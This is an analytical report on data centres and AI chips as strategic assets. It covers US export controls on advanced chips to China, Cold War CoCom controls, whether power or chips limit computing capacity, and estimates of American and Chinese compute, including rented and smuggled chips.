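# Data centres and cloud computing as strategic assets, and the Cold War precedent of limited supercomputer access

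## The basics of computing power, cloud services and export controls

A data centre is a building full of networked computers, and cloud computing is the business of renting out such computers over a network. Governments increasingly treat both as strategic assets because the machines that keep a bank's records can also train artificial intelligence (AI) models or simulate weapons. A state that owns many of these machines, or decides who else may use them, has leverage over states that do not. The United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. It also restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union and its allies for most of the Cold War.

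Both Cold War supercomputer sales and modern cloud services raise the question of whether a state can let a rival use a computer for some purposes and not others. This is difficult because computers are general-purpose. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather by solving the equations of fluid motion step by step can also run a weapons designer's program. A seller who wants to allow forecasting but prevent weapons design has to control the machine's users or the programs they run, or sell a machine too slow for weapons design.

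### What a data centre contains

The costly part of an AI data centre is the AI chip, a processor designed for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, released the H100 in 2022, followed by the H200 and the B200. Stacks of fast memory beside each processor, known as high-bandwidth memory, hold the numbers the chip is working on. Cables and switches typically connect eight chips in a server and thousands of servers in a cluster. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so the operator also needs a large power supply and fans or liquid cooling.

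Computing capacity, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips can perform in a given time once they are installed, powered and connected, so chips stored in a warehouse provide none.

An AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it text or other data and adjusts the weights after each batch so that its predictions improve. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 30 billion weights and 600 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 10²³ operations, far fewer than the leading models require. An H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the training would take one chip about 3,200 days, or a thousand chips a little over three days.

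Running a finished model (inference) uses the hardware differently from training it. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory. At 16 bits each, 30 billion weights fill 60 gigabytes, and an H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so the reading takes about 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. Operators reduce this imbalance by serving many users each time the chip reads the weights, but inference still depends more than training on memory speed, and training depends more on arithmetic speed and the links between chips. The same chip can do both jobs, and its owner can switch between them by loading different software.

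### Renting a computer

A cloud provider rents out the use of computers it owns or operates. The customer chooses the number and type of machines, receives login details and pays by the hour or under a longer contract. Lawyers call using a computer over a network from another location "remote access", and the customer may well be on another continent.

Most laws and bills on the subject take their terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes cloud computing as on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable computing resources", which the provider can supply and take back with little effort. It distinguishes three kinds of service by how much the customer controls.

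- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS).** The customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including its own operating system. The provider keeps control of the underlying hardware.
- **Platform as a service (PaaS).** The customer installs its own applications, using programming languages and tools that the provider supports. It controls those applications and perhaps some settings, but not the operating system or the servers.
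- **Software as a service (SaaS).** The customer uses the provider's own application through a browser or a program interface, and controls little beyond its user settings. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot's website is using software as a service.

Real products do not always fit neatly into one category, and NIST later published a separate guide to telling the three apart. The boundaries have legal consequences. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) is a US bill that would let the government control remote access to export-controlled items. In its analysis of the bill, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that a company can train a model on bare rented machines (IaaS) or on a managed training platform (PaaS). A law that names only IaaS would leave the company free to use PaaS instead.

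### How an export control works

US export controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains, the act lets the president control the export, re-export and transfer within a foreign country of goods, software and technology under US jurisdiction. The president has delegated this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses.

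A distributor that wants to sell a rack of H100s abroad first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The distributor then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The distributor must also check the end user, because BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence even for items others may buy freely. Finally, it must check the end use, because nuclear, missile and military uses have their own restrictions. End-use restrictions generally depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, and BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt further questions.

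If any of these checks reveals a restriction, the distributor needs an export licence, which is government permission for that particular export. BIS may review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which in practice is close to a ban. It can also attach conditions on who uses the item and for what. Conditions and checks meant to keep an exported computer to its declared civilian use are called safeguards. Know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to identify its customers and their owners, serve the same purpose for rented computers.

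American controls still apply to an item when its first buyer resells it to another country. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS also claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. Without that claim, the chip controls would have a large gap, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

These export controls apply to things that move. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, but it narrowed that position in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

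### Measuring a chip

A control on "advanced" chips needs a number. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, and the product comes out the same. That is the point of including the bit length: a designer cannot slip under the limit by quoting speeds for longer, slower numbers. (Formally, BIS counts multiply-and-add steps and doubles them, and takes the highest value across all bit lengths.)

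The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. The same controls apply to a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported these limits when BIS published them in October 2023. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, such changes were meant to prevent buyers from combining many small data-centre chips to match one restricted large chip. A lower tier in the same rule covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

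The values below come from the manufacturers' published specifications. The last column gives each chip's computing performance in H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to add up stocks of different chips.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 0.3 |
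| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the thresholds published in the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density, about 2.9, is too low for the other branch of the lower tier. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is much better at running models than the figure of 0.15 H100-equivalents suggests.

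### Controls on chips for China since 2022

BIS imposed the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China. BIS justified them on the grounds that such computing is used in weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance. Originally, a chip needed a licence only if it both reached a processing performance score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which kept the processing performance of its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly.

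A year later BIS closed that route. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, replaced the link-speed test with tests of TPP and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries. It set a presumption of denial for the arms-embargoed group. It also required a licence for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the firm takes delivery. BIS said it wanted to stop such firms from setting up servers and training their models in other countries. It restated this part of the rule in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026.

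In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List and put controls on high-bandwidth memory itself (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The Biden administration's last and most ambitious move was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and for the weights of certain closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

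Policy then tightened before it loosened. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence even for the H20, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, put this into effect. It moved applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and the MI325X are below both limits, the MI325X only just, and the B200 exceeds both.

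The rule's conditions are a useful example of what a modern export licence requires. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that the total computing performance of the product it ships to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. Before each shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory must test samples from it in the United States. Chips from Taiwan therefore have to enter the country first, and Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes.

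Other conditions concern use. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users or serve weapons programmes, and the buyer may not give such users remote access. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers and secures its site, and must list any intended IaaS customers from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS has thus partly separated permitted from forbidden purposes, at least on paper. But the evidence for compliance with these conditions is much weaker than for those on chip performance, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed, while BIS relies on certifications and customer lists for what happens after delivery. It says it will check these by "any methods it deems appropriate".

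The rule covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai can therefore be considered on its merits, while an application for its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

The latest change, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, though American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. It also formally repeals the diffusion framework of January 2025 and introduces the first licence requirement for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Because of an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules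 used "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the four years as steady expansion "albeit in fits and starts", which is fair if the H200 decision is counted as one of the interruptions.

### CoCom

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, covers CoCom's 45 years from its founding in 1949. Its 17 members agreed on common lists of goods to keep from communist states, including computers, and for a time held China to a stricter list than the Soviet Union. No treaty bound them. Each government issued its own licences and could ask the others for an exception to sell a listed item, which is how many Western computers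 went east legally. Only the United States also controlled the resale of its goods. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom broadly worked, though much of their evidence concerns goods that got past the controls. In the best-known case, in the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that helped make its submarines quieter. The Norwegian trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant.

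## Whether chips or data centres are the scarcer resource

American export controls since 2022 have applied mainly to chips. Several analysts argue that complete AI data centres, with a power supply, a grid connection, permits and financing, are now scarcer than chips, and that a government gains more influence by getting them built quickly than by hoarding chips. This matters for export policy because limiting chip sales only slows a country that has the facilities and power to run the chips.

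The most detailed argument that power is the main constraint comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) contend that investors care most about "time to power", or how long a developer must wait before a site is running. They cite Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who called power the company's biggest problem, and a Wall Street analyst who told them that "power rules everything right now". The technology journalist Morales (2026) writes in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that "the real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids." Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* puts access to computing, power and digital infrastructure on a par with access to oil in earlier periods, but gives no argument for this.

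The Carnegie team thinks chips still matter. It describes their supply as a chokepoint with very few companies: ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits; TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer; and Nvidia.

### The smaller of two numbers

Since chips provide no capacity until they have power, the number a country can actually use is the smaller of two numbers:

usable chips = min(chips available, power available ÷ power per chip)

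OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives a realistic value for the last term. By December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. That is twice the 1,000 watts that Blablová and Rahman (2025) list for the closely related B200 in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The rest powers general-purpose processors, network switches and other equipment around the chip. At this rate, every 100 megawatts supports about 50,000 chips. The rate doesn't show whether chips or power were scarcer at Abilene, because it is just the site's power divided by its number of chips.

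If a country has bought 300,000 of these chips but has only 200 megawatts to spare, it can run 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 stay in a warehouse. Another 100 megawatts would let it run 50,000 more, but buying another 50,000 chips would not increase its computing capacity.

Now suppose a country has 2 gigawatts to spare and only 100,000 chips. Its power could run a million chips, so 1.8 gigawatts would go unused. An export licence for more chips would increase its computing capacity, but more power stations would not.

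Power can partly make up for poor chips. Blablová and Rahman, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put the speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a third of the B200's, and its power draw at 700 watts. Matching 100,000 B200s would take about 300,000 of the Huawei chips. If the surrounding equipment again doubles the power draw, they would need 420 megawatts instead of 200. A country with plenty of electricity can supply that. Getting 300,000 chips is harder, since Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910-series chips in all of 2025. The comparison also overstates how well Huawei's chips would perform, because it uses theoretical speeds and ignores the slower links between them.

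### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The inputs were the costs of equipment, construction, power and staff, each country's taxes, the time to first operation, and revenue over twelve years. They assumed that the site rents out GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them in use 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. They discounted future cash flows at 6% a year after inflation and added a final value of eight times average annual earnings. They ran the model once with on-site gas power until the grid connection is ready and once with grid power alone, then averaged the results.

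The American version of this data centre is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table lists the team's estimates of how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

| Change to the US site | Loss of value ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay | about 550 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Three-month delay | about 178 |
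| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to the buyer | 172 |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Equipment costs no longer deductible up front | 61 |
| Climate as hot as the hottest in the study, not as cool as Finland's | 60 |

The team estimates that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The value rankings closely follow these times. The UAE ranks first, though its figure excludes the effects of the recent war with Iran, and Germany ranks last. The United States ranks second, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth.

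Most of the headline result follows from two of the assumptions. If a site is worth $10 billion and the discount rate is 6%, postponing everything by a year costs 10 − 10/1.06, or about $570 million, which is almost the same as the team's figure. Delay costs this much, and ranks above electricity prices, because the model makes the site so profitable. At the same discount rate, a site worth less than about $7.8 billion would lose more from a doubling of electricity prices than from a year's delay. The team also finds that 5% more revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If that works in reverse, a revenue shortfall of 12 or 13% would make the doubling of electricity prices the larger loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable, and they call revenue the least certain part of the model.

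In another respect, the model probably understates the cost of delay, because it values computing at the market rent. A company racing to train a better AI model than its competitors may value an earlier start far more than that.

The build times are estimates too. For the United States, the team started with Epoch AI's records of 23 large data centres, as of April 2026, and dropped three that had no start date. Build times averaged 13 months for projects with their own power and 25 months for those relying on the grid. The team expected future projects to be slower, so it raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, which average 24. It had less evidence for other countries. Its estimate of 39 months for an Indian site on the grid is based largely on two projects by one American company. The team reports moderate-to-high confidence in the American estimate and moderate-to-low confidence in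 the others.

The bigger problem for the facilities argument is that the model assumes a buyer in any of the ten countries can get GB200 chips, and China is not among the ten. Because the model includes no chip shortage, it can show where a company with access to chips should build, but not that buildings are scarcer than chips.

### Power and grid connections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that tracks energy supply and demand, provides better evidence for the argument. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, projects that this will rise to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA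 warns* (2026). That would be only about 3% of the world's electricity.

The strain is local. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), citing the outlook, reported that planned projects in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak. Fewer than a hundred large AI projects account for 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. At Abilene's 2 kilowatts per chip, that would run 25 million GB200s.

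Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate, higher than the IEA's, that AI data centres will probably draw over 100 gigawatts by 2030. A constant draw of 100 gigawatts would amount to 876 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the IEA projects for data centres of every kind. The two forecasts are compatible only if much of that capacity is idle at any moment. The IEA has kept its projection close to the one it made in 2025, despite booming investment, because it expects shortages to limit construction.

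A large data centre needs a power station with spare output, lines to carry the electricity and transformers to change its voltage, and all three are slow to obtain in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new power source took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to deliver on average, and sometimes five. Utilities built about 700 miles of new transmission line a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years.

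Many developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, uses about 460 megawatts of them at its Colossus site in Tennessee. But GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says its turbines are sold out through 2028. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas power must install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Using satellite tracking, the agency found that only about a fifth of the planned American projects of this kind had begun clearing land or building.

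The queues for grid connections make the shortage look worse than it is. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are stuck in them worldwide, but that figure includes wind farms, solar plants and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks regulatory reform and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. Some requests are also speculative. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay for their place in the queue.

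Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so the timing of data centres' demand also matters. An IEA estimate quoted by the Carnegie team suggests that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts more data-centre capacity if data centres could reduce their use of the grid just 1% of the time. Texas already applies a similar principle to power stations. It lets them connect before the surrounding lines have been upgraded and cuts their output when the lines are full. This gets projects onto the grid in two to three years, instead of the five to seven common elsewhere in the country. A government can therefore relieve part of a power shortage by changing its rules, whereas no rule change would give it a chip industry in three years.

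Chips are not plentiful either, even for buyers unaffected by export controls. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA slide presentation from June 2026, lists memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processors into one unit) among the bottlenecks to building data centres, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also lists chips, turbines and transformers as limits on growth. The agency's own publications thus give less support to a contrast between grids and chips than Morales suggests.

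### Different countries, different limits

Chips and the servers that hold them make up about 80% of the capital cost of a current AI data centre, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That share does not show that chips are the scarcer resource, because a late transformer can delay a building full of servers that cost a hundred times as much. It does explain why the team found that cheap land and labour do little for a country, since they affect only the remaining fifth of the cost. It also explains their finding that delays are expensive, since the servers earn nothing while they wait for power.

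China resembles the second of the two imaginary countries above. It generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves say it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

A rough calculation supports them. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and that Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million processors to China. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, which is twice the rated draw of an H100 and generous for most of these models, together they would need about 1.7 gigawatts, or 15 terawatt-hours over a full year. That is less than 0.2% of the 9,500 terawatt-hours China generated in 2023.

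Chips are much harder for China to obtain. Export controls deny its manufacturers the best equipment. With the equipment it has, SMIC, Huawei's main supplier, reportedly had a yield (the share of chips that work) of under 50% in 2025, compared with about 90% at TSMC for chips of the same generation. Developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that China would stay at least one hardware generation behind unless it solved several hard problems quickly or the controls eroded. The controls loosened six months later, when BIS began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China. Domestic production has still not caught up, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect China to make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026.

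German companies can buy the chips, but a typical data centre in Germany takes three and a half years to start running. The UAE can build almost twice as fast but depends on American companies for the chips.

The argument that data centres are the scarcer resource therefore describes the United States and its allies fairly well, but it describes China badly. A government that wants to limit China's computing capacity still needs to control chips. A country with spare electricity and few chips also has a strong reason to rent chips abroad, and a rule that covers only shipments does not prevent this.

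### The comparison with oil

People who see data centres as a source of national power often compare them to oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI capacity could gain a position similar to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that coordinates production to influence prices. They think even a single-digit share would be enough to hurt others, provided the hosts could credibly take it offline.

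One difference from oil is that computing can't be stored, so a cut-off would hurt both seller and buyer sooner than an oil embargo does. A state that stops pumping oil can sell it later, but an hour of unused chip time is lost. By the Carnegie team's figures, the owners of a new 100-megawatt site would give up nearly $200 million in revenue for each month it was switched off. Oil importers hold reserves against an embargo, but a hospital or an army that runs its AI on foreign machines has nothing to draw on when access ends.

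The harm from withdrawing computing capacity would depend on how much spare capacity remained elsewhere. If chips everywhere are busy 70% of the time, as the Carnegie model assumes for its own site, and a group of hosts withdraws 5% of the world's capacity, the remaining 95% could do the same work by running about 74% of the time. But much of the spare capacity is available at the wrong hours or belongs to companies that would keep it for themselves, so prices would rise. Still, a single-digit share of capacity seems to give hosts less leverage than the comparison with OPEC implies.

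Chips also age much faster than oil fields. Operators replace them every three to six years, so a host that loses access to new ones soon has an outdated data centre. The building and grid connection last longer, and in the Carnegie model they serve three generations of chips over twelve years. Using Epoch AI's data, the Carnegie team found that newer chips do more calculation per watt while the price of each calculation falls at roughly the same rate. A given power supply would then bring in about as much revenue with each new generation, although an error of a few percentage points in either trend would change that result considerably. This is a good reason to value powered sites, but only for owners who can keep buying chips.

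Unlike oil fields, data centres can go anywhere with power and a network connection. For most current uses of AI, the delay in sending a request to another continent and back matters little, so customers can switch to data centres abroad. The exceptions are work that privacy laws keep in the country and uses, such as industrial robots, that need an immediate response. A host country's leverage is therefore greatest during the two to four years it takes others to build a replacement.

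Oil exporters generally control their own oil, but a country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may control little. It can tax, inspect and regulate the site, and it could cut the power in a crisis. However, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, it does not automatically control the models that run there. It also cannot make the next generation of chips. The OPEC comparison fits the countries that supply the chips better than the hosts, because nobody can replace TSMC or ASML in two to four years.

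### Falling costs and growing demand

A lead in capacity is worth less if the same result soon takes far less computing. The IEA estimates that the energy used for each AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, thanks to better software and hardware. Energy is only a rough guide to the computing capacity a task requires, since part of the saving comes from more efficient chips, but it gives a sense of how quickly a lead might shrink. Suppose one country has R times the capacity of another, and the capacity needed for a given task falls by a factor of g each year. The country that is behind can then do what the leader could do at the start after

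log R ÷ log g years

By this measure, a fivefold lead lasts about eight months if the yearly improvement is tenfold, and even a hundredfold lead lasts only two years.

The usual reply is that people also take on more demanding tasks. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer, according to the IEA. Cheaper AI has so far led to more use of the machines. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while the major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. If the energy per task fell tenfold over the same period, these centres did the equivalent of fifteen times as many tasks of the old kind.

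That growth is not guaranteed. The IEA notes that technology companies can no longer fund the building programme alone, so it now depends on lenders and investors who expect high returns. Eastmoney reports that the World Energy Outlook puts investment at $565 billion in 2025 and about $4 trillion by 2030. If revenue falls short, there could be spare capacity for years, and controlling access to it would give little leverage.

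As long as demand keeps growing, the reply is right about the overall balance between countries. Cheaper computing also helps the leader, so a country with five times the capacity can still run five times as many agents or use five times as much computation to train a model. But the objection holds for any single ability. If an export control is meant to keep a rival from doing one thing that AI can already do, and costs keep falling at this rate, the control may delay the rival by only months.

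## How much computing capacity the United States and China own and rent

Nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. China's share is between 5 and 15%, depending on what the analyst counts. If an American company owns a server in Malaysia and rents it to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, the server is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

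### National shares

The most widely quoted shares come from Epoch AI, which found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) adds a figure of under 5% for the European Union and describes the American share as capacity the country "controls", but the data classify clusters by location, regardless of who owns them. The dataset also covers only 10–20% of global capacity, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind it.

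The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because China discloses so little. China's share could still be below 15%, however, because the data also omit many American chips. In another reading of the same research, Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* puts American capacity at nine times China's and 17 times the EU's. If the American share is 75%, these ratios imply about 8% for China and about 4% for the EU.

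Epoch AI has since produced a better estimate from customs records and domestic production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly in chips it designed itself. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

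The analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count both owned and rented capacity in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
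| Known AI clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI chips since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips by owner, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | over 70% for five companies | just over 5% |
| Chips owned, smuggled or rented (ChinaTalk) | Early 2026 | no estimate | about 14% |

### China's legal purchases and domestic chips

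Zakaria added up four sources of supply. The ranges are meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
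| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and sold China special models that analysts can trace in the companies' accounts. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. These H20s make up nearly half of the legal total, even though each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. The total leaves out H200s, because ChinaTalk could not confirm any orders.

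Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers supply the remaining 204,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chip count is roughly twice what Blablová and Rahman's figures for 2024 and 2025 implied, but not all of its chips are fully Chinese. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* notes that much of Huawei's production relies on a stockpile of unpackaged processors that TSMC made before export controls tightened.

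These totals are a poor guide to the quality of the chips. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few tightly connected data centres. The other has 7 million chips, mostly old or designed for inference, and only 50,000 of the newest. The second country would be much worse at training large models, because its chips would be idle for longer while data arrived from memory and from other chips. China is closer to the second country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

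### Smuggled chips

Because smuggling is secret, analysts have to work from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates that smuggled computing capacity totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the range of results.

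The simulation estimates the total in two ways. One starts with chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumed that roughly a quarter of all diversion becomes public, with a range of 10 to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million, but Epoch AI also discounted the cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The resulting median was 530,000.

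Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, although it alleges most of the servers went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but nobody has proved it.

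The second approach starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, giving the diversion estimate more weight. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval. The narrower interval would be reasonable if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but both rely on several of the same smuggling cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

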